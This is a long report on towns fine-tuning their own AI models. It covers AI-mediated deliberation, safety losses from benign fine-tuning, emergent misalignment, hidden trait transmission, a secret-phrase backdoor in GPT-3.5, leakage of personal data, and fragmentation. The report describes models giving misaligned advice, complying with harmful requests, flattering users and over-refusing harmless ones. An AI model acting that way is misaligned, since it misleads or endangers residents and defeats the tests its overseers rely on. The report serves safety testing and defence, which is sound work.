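*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tried the Habermas Machine's method with Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model that a town could easily run. One test measured how badly a statement fit the participants' opinions, especially those of the person it fit worst. The score was 15.54 with one candidate statement and 15.55 with fifty (lower is better), so using a simulated election to choose among candidates seems to have added nothing. In the original Habermas Machine experiments, the election contributed more than any other part. The difference may come from how well each system predicted people's rankings. But language models produced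 the scores in this test, so the test doesn't show which statements residents would prefer.

Nobody has shown that the method works for a whole town either. The original groups had at most five people writing opinions. Tessler and colleagues (2026) worry that a model asked to combine 1,000 opinions could produce something bland or include opinions nobody expressed. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results in two further rounds. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

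This would make mistakes easier to find, but it could also remove minorities early. If 100 of the residents were renters and one sat at each table, they could all be outvoted 9–1 and disappear after the first round. The town would have to seat some of them together to prevent this.

A more radical idea is to let AI representatives deliberate for people. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with an AI mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives would save people that effort, but the representatives might agree with each other too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports this tendency on a reasoning task, and political questions may be harder because they often have no correct answer to agree on.

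### The AI penalty

Residents can benefit from any of this only if they take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas to match the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberation, three assigned at random to AI and three to people. They then said how interested they would be in joining and how good they expected the process to be.

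Assigning a task to AI reduced both ratings. Interest fell by 0.30 points from an overall average of about 4. That is only 0.15 standard deviations, so most people's answers would have changed little. Expected quality fell by 0.29 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations.

People who saw serious risks or few benefits in AI were the most put off. People who used AI less, and those who doubted it could develop humanlike qualities such as a sense of humour, were also less interested in taking part. People who saw large benefits in AI were more willing to join an AI-run process than a human one. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

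Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new divide, separate from the familiar ones of education and income. But it might still overlap with them, because the main analysis tested whether education and income affect people's willingness to deliberate in general, not whether they change how people react to AI.

Respondents particularly disliked having AI summarise, organise or combine people's arguments, the tasks researchers tend to find most promising. They minded AI fact-checking much less. A town that wants to keep sceptics involved could have a person write the official summary and use AI to check it for omissions.

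The survey measured reactions to a description, and people may warm to a system once they try it, as the Habermas Machine's participants seem to have done. But those participants had already agreed to take part, and a town has to persuade people who have never seen the system. The survey didn't test whether people would feel better about a model that residents control. If they would, that might be one of the better arguments for a locally governed model. A town could test this by sending two versions of the invitation, only one of which says that residents control the model.

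### What AI did in real deliberations

**Taiwan.** The best-known example is the assembly that Tang describes as a response to scam advertisements. Its official subject was broader. According to *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, participants discussed how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information, and whether to rely on self-regulation or government oversight.

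The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups, including 12 groups of people who worked in digital jobs. The organisers matched the participants to the population by age, gender and region, but people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

The groups met on Stanford's platform, which moderated the discussions and produced transcripts. Under the rule Tang describes, "AI only facilitates", and participants had to convince the others at their table before an idea could go further. Each group also chose two questions for a panel of experts, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024). Afterwards, about 85% of participants supported stronger self-regulation by platforms, and 89%, up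 only 2.6 points, wanted platforms to detect AI-generated content.

Tang writes in AI Frontiers that the laws that followed had unanimous support in parliament and that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025, but gives no figures on the advertisements. The assembly wasn't the only reason for the laws. The ministry's report links the results to an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed, and Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, dates the government's shift towards fighting fraud to 2022.

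**Bowling Green**, Kentucky, used AI mainly to sort ideas. In early 2025, residents spent a month discussing how the city should handle rapid growth. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, reports that clergy, teachers, business owners and other local leaders first held conversations in people's living rooms to build trust. Nearly 8,000 residents then contributed 2,000 ideas through Polis and cast over a million votes.

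Software from Jigsaw, a Google research unit, organised the material into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Lukensmeyer also says it found 3,940 "unique concepts" but doesn't explain how these relate to the two thousand ideas. Lukensmeyer is impressed that the software's output reflected residents' wish not to become another Nashville, and says this required intimate knowledge of the region. But residents may simply have mentioned Nashville in their comments. If so, a general model can pick up a good deal of local context from the comments alone.

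California launched Engaged California after the Los Angeles fires of early 2025 to involve residents in the recovery. Tens of thousands took part in the first phase, and the organisers looked for themes and disagreements to take into deeper discussions. Weinberg argues that only AI can analyse responses to such a complex subject at this scale. *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (Tang, 2026) reports that the state later used the programme to ask government workers how to make their organisations more efficient.

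Its biggest missed opportunity was translating residents' comments. The state provided information in English, Spanish, Korean, Tagalog, Vietnamese, Armenian and two forms of written Chinese, and people could comment in their own language. But nobody translated the comments, so a Korean speaker and an Armenian speaker who had both lost their homes might not have been able to read each other's posts. Commercial tools support all of these languages, so the state could have fixed this without training a model.

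None of these cases shows that a locally tuned model was needed. Taiwan comes closest, because Tang says the organisers used TAIDE, the country's own fine-tuned model, to combine the groups' proposals. But neither Tang nor the ministry reports comparing TAIDE's output with that of an ordinary model.

Fort Collins, Colorado, used much less AI in another dispute about land. Residents had fought for years over a 165-acre former stadium site. AI helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long responses, but 20 randomly selected residents proposed the plan after meeting for thirty hours with trained facilitators. It combined recreation, restored habitat and space for community events. Lukensmeyer reports that 67% supported the plan in a citywide vote, while 45% supported a rival measure for a single use. The vote is better evidence of common ground than a high rating for a statement, because most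 of the voters had not attended the meetings.

### Can a model tuned to a community mediate within it?

Suppose a town fine-tunes its model on ten years of planning comments, 80% of them written by homeowners. The model might learn to describe a height limit as "protecting the neighbourhood" instead of "restricting new housing". This would accurately reflect the majority's norms, which was the purpose of the training, but a renter would have good reason to object to the model as a mediator.

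Writing the majority's norms into a prompt would cause the same problem, but residents could at least read the prompt and complain. If those norms are in the weights, residents would have to discover them from the model's answers.

Tang describes community-tuned assistants as mediators between global technologies and local realities. The tuning makes sense when the other party is a distant company, because the community wants an assistant that favors its interests. It works much less well when both parties are neighbors.

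A town can safely teach a mediator local place names, languages, and norms that all sides of a dispute share. Homeowners and renters may agree, for example, that everyone gets three minutes to speak, or that nobody should name a neighbour's children. The difficulty is with norms that are themselves part of the dispute, and with training data that mixes shared and disputed norms.

**Rewarding agreement across groups.** Tang proposes Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, which rewards text that people on both sides of a dispute rate well. This should discourage the model from just repeating what homeowners say. It works best when the dispute has several parts that people can trade, as in Fort Collins. The four-storey building might also have such parts, including parking, the height at the back and a share of cheaper apartments. If the only question is whether to allow a fourth storey,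 the model will be rewarded for avoiding the question.

The town also has to decide how much power to give a minority. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could weigh everyone's predicted preferences equally or consider only the most dissatisfied participant. Equal weighting can leave a minority with very little influence, while considering only the most dissatisfied participant gives one stubborn resident nearly a veto and an incentive to exaggerate. Because neither setting is neutral, residents should choose one before they know which side it will help.

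Peter and Devlin's voter chatbot would present the range of reasonable positions, which they call "Overton pluralism." They reject giving each view space in proportion to its popularity, at least for advising voters. The same approach suits the planning hearing well, because the board needs to understand the renters' argument even if only 30 of the 300 comments make it. It also removes the incentive to hide disagreement behind vague wording.

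Someone still has to decide which positions are reasonable and which comes first. The town could randomize the order and ask a few people from each side to correct the paragraph about their own position. The corrections would catch most unfair descriptions, but people who aren't there, such as the future tenants, couldn't check theirs, so a housing charity might have to do it for them.

Peter and Devlin add that training on human preferences narrows the range of a model's answers, which is usually a drawback but may be useful for political information because it keeps answers consistent across users.

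**Outside oversight.** Peter and Devlin want democratic institutions or trusted third parties to oversee their voter chatbot. Weinberg proposes that a summarising tool be used only if independent tests show that it preserves dissenting and uncommon views as well as human summarisers do. An outside body is also a safeguard against officials who might slant the model on purpose.

Outsiders have their own views and may miss things that any resident would notice, so they are better suited to checking a summary against the original comments than to deciding on a fair compromise. A university or a neighbouring town could do the checking, provided it has access to every comment.

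The town could test the model for neutrality by giving it 200 invented comments in favour of the building and 100 against, then reversing the numbers while keeping the arguments the same. A neutral model should treat the smaller side equally well both times. If the model gives the homeowners' case a full paragraph when they are outnumbered but gives the renters' case only half a sentence when they are outnumbered, the town should use a different model for the hearing. It could still use the tuned one for translation.

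## How can fine-tuning make a model unsafe or open to misuse?

A town might fine-tune a model only to translate or answer zoning questions, but this changes weights the model also uses for everything else, including refusing dangerous requests. Most of the published evidence is about fine-tuning that weakens these refusals by accident, which is also a more likely problem for a well-meaning town than deliberate misuse.

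### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether those refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning. They trained two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share that got a 5.

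| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns from new examples, and training it only to be helpful may conflict with training it to avoid harm. Both could affect the zoning assistant. All 2,000 of its examples would show a question followed by a helpful answer, and the training loss measures only how well the model predicts those answers, so it doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at refusing.

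Fine-tuning weakened some refusals more than others. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst categories. Weaker refusals on political campaigning are a concern for a town hall.

Both models are now very old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English and translated them into eight other languages. They used each version to train six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, then made 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of the training data.

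Training Gemma 3 4B in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training it in languages other than English generally made it comply less often in English, so a city like Boston that tested only in English could have mistakenly concluded that its model had become safer.

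The smallest Gemma did worse. Its compliance in Portuguese rose from 17.7% to 60.3%, or to 42.5% with gentler training settings. The smallest Qwen became less compliant, apparently because training had damaged it more generally. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably predict these changes. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and the larger ones changed less than the smallest, so an 8- or 70-billion-weight model might change less still.

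Safety also varies between languages before anyone fine-tunes a model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages. Olmo 3.1 32B, a fully open American model, complied with none of the English originals but with 13.7% of the translations. The first Apertus 70B complied with 8.5% in English and 13.0% in translation, while Llama 3.3 70B complied less often in translation than in English.

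They then rewrote some requests to mention real local groups, events and institutions, leaving the rest of the wording unchanged. Models failed about as often on these as on the plain translations, but fewer than half of the failures were on the same requests. A town therefore needs some test questions written by people who live there.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In these experiments, the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found a stranger failure, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original.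 For instance, when a user complained of being bored, it suggested looking for expired medication to take.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. They therefore suspect that the model was picking up the apparent intent behind the answers. The misaligned model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so testing refusals alone would not have revealed the problem.

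Training on bad advice can make a model misaligned, just as training on bad code can. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B's share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. A city could create similar data by accident. If New York had trained a new model on its old chatbot's answers without checking them, the training data would have included confident advice to break the law.

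A few mistakes in the training data probably won't cause this effect. Betley and colleagues cite research in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before it appeared. If zoning answers work the same way, a few dozen planners' errors among 2,000 examples would be too few to cause it.

Attempts to reproduce the effect in open models have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used insecure code on 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found it more widely. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score compares the rate of a behaviour before and after training:

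score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after would score 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.306 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.079.

The choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from the original research, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models. Other datasets had much larger effects. But the models trained on insecure code also became more discriminatory on the longer test, so a rate of zero on the eight questions is weak evidence that a model is safe.

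A town should not choose Qwen3.8 on its score alone, because Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset and suspect that their adapter reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual design to change it much. Their control models, which are more relevant to a town, were trained on good answers to the same questions, and their scores stayed near zero. This suggests that accurate, well-meant examples are unlikely to cause emergent misalignment, although they can still weaken refusals.

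### Traits hidden in training data

Checking every training example does not catch every trait a model can pick up from the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except plain numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on what remained. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

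Misalignment passed from one model to another in the same way. The researchers took a model trained on insecure code, had it solve school math problems, and kept only the correct solutions that showed no sign of misalignment. A model trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

This happened only when both models had the same base model, or very closely related ones. Cloud and colleagues explain why with a proof for a simplified case. If two networks start with the same weights, training the first to imitate the second's output on any subject moves the first's weights in roughly the direction the second's have already moved. The effect was less consistent in the open-weight models they tried, and it disappeared when they put the same data in a prompt instead of training on it.

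Towns will be tempted to have a model write their fine-tuning examples, because planners' time is expensive. The untuned base model is a reasonably safe choice, since it has no new trait to pass on, and so is a model from an unrelated family. It is riskier for ten towns to share a base model and trade examples written by their tuned versions, though this arrangement looks the most efficient. If one town's model has picked up a harmful trait, the other nine could acquire it from examples that their planners had read and approved. Each batch of examples should come with a record of which model wrote it.

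### Leaking residents' details

A fine-tuned model can also memorize information it should not repeat. Willison describes a man who trained GPT-3.5 on 140,000 of his workplace messages and asked it for a blog post. The model replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning." It had learned his habits from the messages, but workplace messages also contain names, illnesses and complaints about colleagues, which a model could repeat too.

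A model can also memorise facts from its training data, as Pon's adapter for a veterans' organisation did after hundreds of passes through the same text. A town that trains on its examples three times takes less of a risk, but repetition within the data matters too. The model is more likely to memorise details about a resident who complained about the same neighbour forty times than about one who wrote once.

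Removing personal details before training is much safer than training the model not to reveal them, since further training could weaken that refusal along with others. An assistant that can search case files may also quote one to the wrong person, so the search system has to check who is asking before it passes anything to the model.

### Deliberate misuse

An official who wants a friendlier assistant could add a sentence about the mayor's repaving programme to every example answer about potholes. Residents would then hear about the mayor's achievements every time they reported a pothole, even though each answer would be true and the model would still refuse to tell anyone how to vote.

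Ordinary tests may not reveal deliberate tampering. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of harmful requests, about as few as the original model. When the requests contained a secret phrase, the rate rose to 63.3%. A town can't test every possible phrase, so it has to know who supplied the data, who ran the training and whether the file on the server is the one that passed the tests.

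Anyone with access to the chat logs could monitor residents without fine-tuning, by having an ordinary model list the people who had asked about tenants' rights or how to recall a council member. Fine-tuning would make the sorting cost less and perhaps make it more accurate. The main protection is to store the logs without names and delete them quickly.

Groups can misuse a model without officials being involved. A neighbourhood forum that is hostile to newcomers could train a model on its most popular posts and use it to answer people who ask about moving there. Gerard and Volkova say that, with their method, any correction of a community's harmful norms has to come from filtering the data or adding safeguards afterwards. A filter built elsewhere may miss the forum's local nickname for an ethnic group.

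Third parties may also misuse a model that a town has published. For example, a scammer could use an adapter that writes exactly like the buildings department to write fake permit invoices to residents.

### Does a town's adapter add any danger?

Defenders of open models often argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. Anyone can download the base model, and Qi and colleagues found that deliberately removing a model's safeguards takes little data or money. A criminal who wants a model that will answer harmful requests therefore doesn't need a zoning adapter, and keeping the adapter secret would protect almost nobody.

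This seems right for the zoning adapter. Even if it now refuses harmful requests slightly less often, it is less useful to a criminal than a model made for crime.

Releasing a fine-tuned model adds risk when it contains something the base model lacks. The clearest case is personal data. A town can limit the number of questions people ask its own service and notice when someone is trying to extract phone numbers, but a person with a downloaded copy can try millions of times in private. An adapter trained on the water utility's emergency plans would be worse, because it could reveal where the water system is weak.

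Language is a harder case. If Boston taught a model fluent Cape Verdean Creole, scammers could use it to write to Creole speakers, who may get fewer scams now because existing tools handle the language badly. The benefits of translation probably far outweigh this added risk, but the city should at least warn people. It could also offer the translator as a service and keep the adapter private.

Marginal risk is also irrelevant to how the town's own service affects residents. Suppose a parent asks the town's assistant what to do because a child has swallowed cleaning fluid. If the original model would have advised calling poison control and the tuned one suggests a home remedy, the town caused the difference, and the availability of worse models for download does not make the child any safer.

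Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was uncertain whether anyone would be liable under US law if fine-tuning removed a developer's safeguards and somebody got hurt. They noted that the fine-tuning might break the causal link between the original developer and the harm. They advise anyone who adapts a model for the public to invest in safety as if the original safeguards might be gone, which is sensible for a town too.

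### Which defences work?

Including refusals in the training data can reduce the loss of safety from fine-tuning, but may not eliminate it. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 examples. The share of GPT-3.5's answers with the worst rating fell from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, which was still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples did no better than adding 250.

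Neuwinger and colleagues had better results with a much larger collection in 44 languages. They trained small open models on a mix of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests worded like the refused ones, and general instructions, and then on preferences. All figures are percentages, before and after this training.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | School mathematics |
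|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models became safer, and the improvement was nearly as large in languages missing from the training data, which is good news for small languages. But all four got worse at mathematics, and Olmo began refusing many requests that it should have answered. The real rate of mistaken refusals may be lower than measured, because human reviewers thought some of the "harmless" requests were not harmless. The researchers didn't add any town's own examples, so it is unclear how much of the safety gain would remain after local fine-tuning. A town could test this by mixing a few hundred of the researchers' examples with its own 2,000.

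**Stopping training early** takes few resources and is worth doing, but it is not a dependable way to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average. Betley and colleagues tracked the same process in another model and doubted that early stopping would work. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no clearly better-aligned version that had learned the task equally well.

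Further training is a poor way to repair a model that fine-tuning has made unsafe. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that the quick recoveries reported earlier largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. In the experiment with financial advice, adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to a little over 20%, but the rate before fine-tuning was zero. A town that trained an adapter can more easily remove it and go back to the base model.

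**Filters outside the model.** A separate program can check each question and answer, and fine-tuning the assistant doesn't change it. But these filters vary in quality. Qi and colleagues gave three moderation tools 100 plainly harmful requests, and the tools flagged between 4% and 17% of them, while GPT-4 flagged every harmful example. The tools are old, but the gap suggests using a capable language model as the filter. Even a good filter won't flag a wrong height limit or an unfair summary.

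Developers can filter dangerous material out of a base model's pretraining data, so that later fine-tuning has less of it to bring back. A town can't do this itself, but it can ask whether the developer did. Filtering doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which narrow fine-tuning caused it with all four of the pretraining data mixtures they used.

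In a staged release, staff could use the assistant first, as in Chattanooga, then perhaps fifty residents, then everyone. This limits how many people a mistake can reach and reveals questions that the test writers didn't think of. However, fifty people may never encounter a rare failure.

Withholding the adapter prevents strangers from reusing it or searching it for personal data, but other towns can't reuse it either, and outside researchers need the town's permission to examine it. For most zoning adapters, publishing seems fine once the town has checked the training data for personal details. A town that is unsure should wait, since it can't undo a release.

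### A minimum test plan

A small city can test for most of these accidents in about a week. It can reuse the blind comparison of tuned and untuned models that it needs for judging quality, with the same filter on both models and two people marking each answer. The limits below are only a starting point, because no official standard exists for them.

| Test | Prompts | Delay the launch if |
|---|---|---|
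| Harmful requests | 150 from a published set and 50 written locally | Harmful answers rise by more than 3 percentage points, or any answer could get someone killed |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to demolish a garage | 100 | The tuned model refuses more than five |
| Everyday questions unrelated to the training data | 100 | Any answer encourages harm or shows contempt for a group |
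| Political questions with the names or sides swapped | 50 pairs | The model consistently treats one side better |
| Attempts to get personal details | 50 | The model reveals any |

This adds up to 550 prompts and 1,100 answers. At a minute per answer, marking takes each person about 18 hours. At $60 an hour, the total cost is $2,200.

The city needs to repeat the first two tests in every language the service offers, at about $1,200 each. Hawkins and colleagues have published their harmful test requests in nine languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues theirs in 60. If a language is missing from both sets, the city will have to pay speakers to translate the requests, and should warn them that the content is unpleasant.

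For the last test, the city can put ten invented residents with invented phone numbers into a trial version's training data. If testers can get the model to reveal the numbers, real details would be at risk too. The city should then remove the invented residents from the data and train the final version, which needs its own round of tests.

Small samples can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If the model gives no harmful answers to 200 harmful requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A rise of 3 percentage points could be chance, so testers should try another 200 requests before deciding. Some of the requests should also use common tricks to disguise their harmful purpose. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, such tricks raised Apertus 1.5's rate of harmful answers from about 2% to about 25%.

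The city should rerun the tests whenever it changes the base model, adapter, instructions or filter. If it plans to publish the adapter, it should also test the tuned model without the filter, because that is what other people will download. During the first month, it should give residents a button to report bad answers and keep the untuned version ready so staff can switch back the same day.

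## Would many local models fragment public life?

A town can test its assistant thoroughly and still end up with one that disagrees with the assistant in the next town. Critics call this fragmentation, a word that covers at least four different problems:

- Residents of different towns hear different facts.
- Some towns' residents get worse service, or worse information about their rights.
- Every town pays for the same work, and none can afford to do its safety testing well.
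- Nobody can stop a town that ignores limits the others have accepted.

No study seems to have compared towns that run their own model with towns that don't. The evidence comes from experiments on models and individual users, and some of it supports the opposite worry, that a few global models will make everyone argue alike.

### Different facts in different places

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, fine-tuned pairs of identical open-weight models on simulated feedback. In each pair, one copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They then gave both copies 160 new survey questions on which the two parties' voters differ most.

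The copies of the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, chose different answers on 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS 20B and 12% for Mistral 7B. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave the more Democratic answers on average. The Qwen copies differed about as often on subjects left out of training.

These numbers are probably close to a worst case. Few towns are that one-sided, and with gentler training the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3–4% of the questions. Some of the divergence could also be chance, since nobody measured how far apart two copies trained on the same feedback would end up. More importantly, the questions asked for opinions, and a model that leans Republican on taxes may still give the correct height limit. The experiment is therefore good evidence about slant but only weak evidence about facts.

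Törnberg and colleagues worry about a spiral in which people choose a model that suits their politics, the model learns from them, and it attracts more people like them. Residents don't choose their town's assistant, but people already sort themselves politically, to some extent, by where they live. An assistant that keeps learning from residents' ratings would therefore get politically lopsided feedback from the start. A town that trains its assistant once, on answers its planners approved, avoids most of this problem.

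A single global model wouldn't necessarily give everyone the same account of events either. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning answers from three shared models changed with the language of the question. The pattern roughly followed how countries that speak those languages vote at the United Nations. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which covered nine models and 24 political issues, also found that language was the most effective way to change a model's stance.

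The choice of base model matters here too. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training, the training that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably in clashes between pairs of countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. Six of the seven were close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, all three Western models were less favourable to China than before, and three of the four Chinese models were more favourable. With seven models, that split could be a coincidence, but the change in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which ended up favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1, was too large to be one.

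A model can evidently become slanted after pre-training, which is when a town would do its own training. Two towns that adapt chat models from different countries may also end up with models that present different views of Taiwan.

This is probably the easiest of the four problems to limit, because two assistants can retrieve the same official documents even if their owners disagree about everything else.

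### Could global models make everyone argue alike?

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models' answers to the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates with 1,039 essays by people. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models' answers recommended keeping essential hygiene and giving up on total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about advertising, religious ritual or cultural differences. Asking for varied answers helped, but a typical model's answers still covered only about half of the arguments people had made.

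The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. The newspaper presumably invited its writers partly because they would disagree, and nine ordinary readers would have repeated each other more. The three hundred comments on the four-storey building would probably also repeat each other a lot. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline.

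People may also adopt the models' arguments. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

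The second experiment, which avoids this problem, had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021. The edits pushed the essays in the same direction whichever model made them, and changed the meaning even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. A resident who asks an assistant to tidy up an angry comment about the building could end up submitting a milder one.

Slanted suggestions can change what people think as well as what they write. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people, in which a deliberately biased writing assistant moved participants almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who got AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and a disclaimer did little to protect them. People may be no warier of a foreign model.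 In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), the AI's perceived nationality did not affect how far 403 participants moved towards its position.

Switching between global models offers less political variety than it might seem. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that liberals approved of every model's default answers more than conservatives did, except for Grok's. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reported that in Sweden's 2026 election, chatbots' answers tended towards the Social Democrats' position, and only Grok's were tied between the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates.

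However, models that influence people in similar ways don't necessarily make their opinions more similar. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, most of them about policy proposals and the rest, as a control group, about travel. The six models shifted opinions in much the same way, but the spread of opinion on US political questions grew slightly, by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This increase was not significantly larger than the control group's. When people had deliberated about the same proposals with each other, the spread had shrunk by 0.13 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been telling users what they wanted to hear.

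The evidence that models make writing more uniform is fairly strong, while the evidence that they make opinions more uniform is mixed. Local models could add some variety between towns, but not necessarily within one. If everyone in a town writes with the same assistant, a renter's unusual argument could be lost as easily with city hall's model as with OpenAI's.

### Unequal services and rights

Differences between towns' AI assistants are harder for residents to see than existing differences in library hours or bus routes, which few people call fragmentation. Anyone can read the opening hours on the next town's library door, but a resident whose assistant gives the wrong deadline for appealing an eviction won't know that the next town's assistant gives the right one.

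Differences in wealth would widen such gaps. A rich town could run its safety tests in five languages, while a poor one might run them only in English.

A town's own model can also be worse than the one it replaces. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, human evaluators gave GPT-4o a perfect 5.0 for cultural fit on Norwegian questions and Nordic-Llama3-8B, a model made for the region, 1.8. The Nordic model is small, so this is poor evidence against local tuning in general, but most towns could only afford to run small models.

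It seems reasonable for towns' assistants to differ in polish, speed and extra features, but it is much harder to defend differences in what they tell residents about rights that state or national law gives everyone. If state law entitles every tenant to 60 days' notice, no town's assistant should tell tenants they get 30.

### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

Towns can reduce the waste by sharing safety tests as well as staff and servers. Suppose 100 towns use the same base model, and each compares its tuned version with the original on the same 150 published harmful requests. They would repeat the same test of the original 100 times. If each town used a different 150 requests and published its results, together they would test the original on 15,000 requests with roughly the same amount of marking. If the original failed on none of them, the towns could put its true failure rate on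 requests of this kind below about 0.02%, instead of 2%. Each town would still have to test its own adapter.

Sharing a base model has a cost of its own, because the towns will tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this on forecasting questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

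effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

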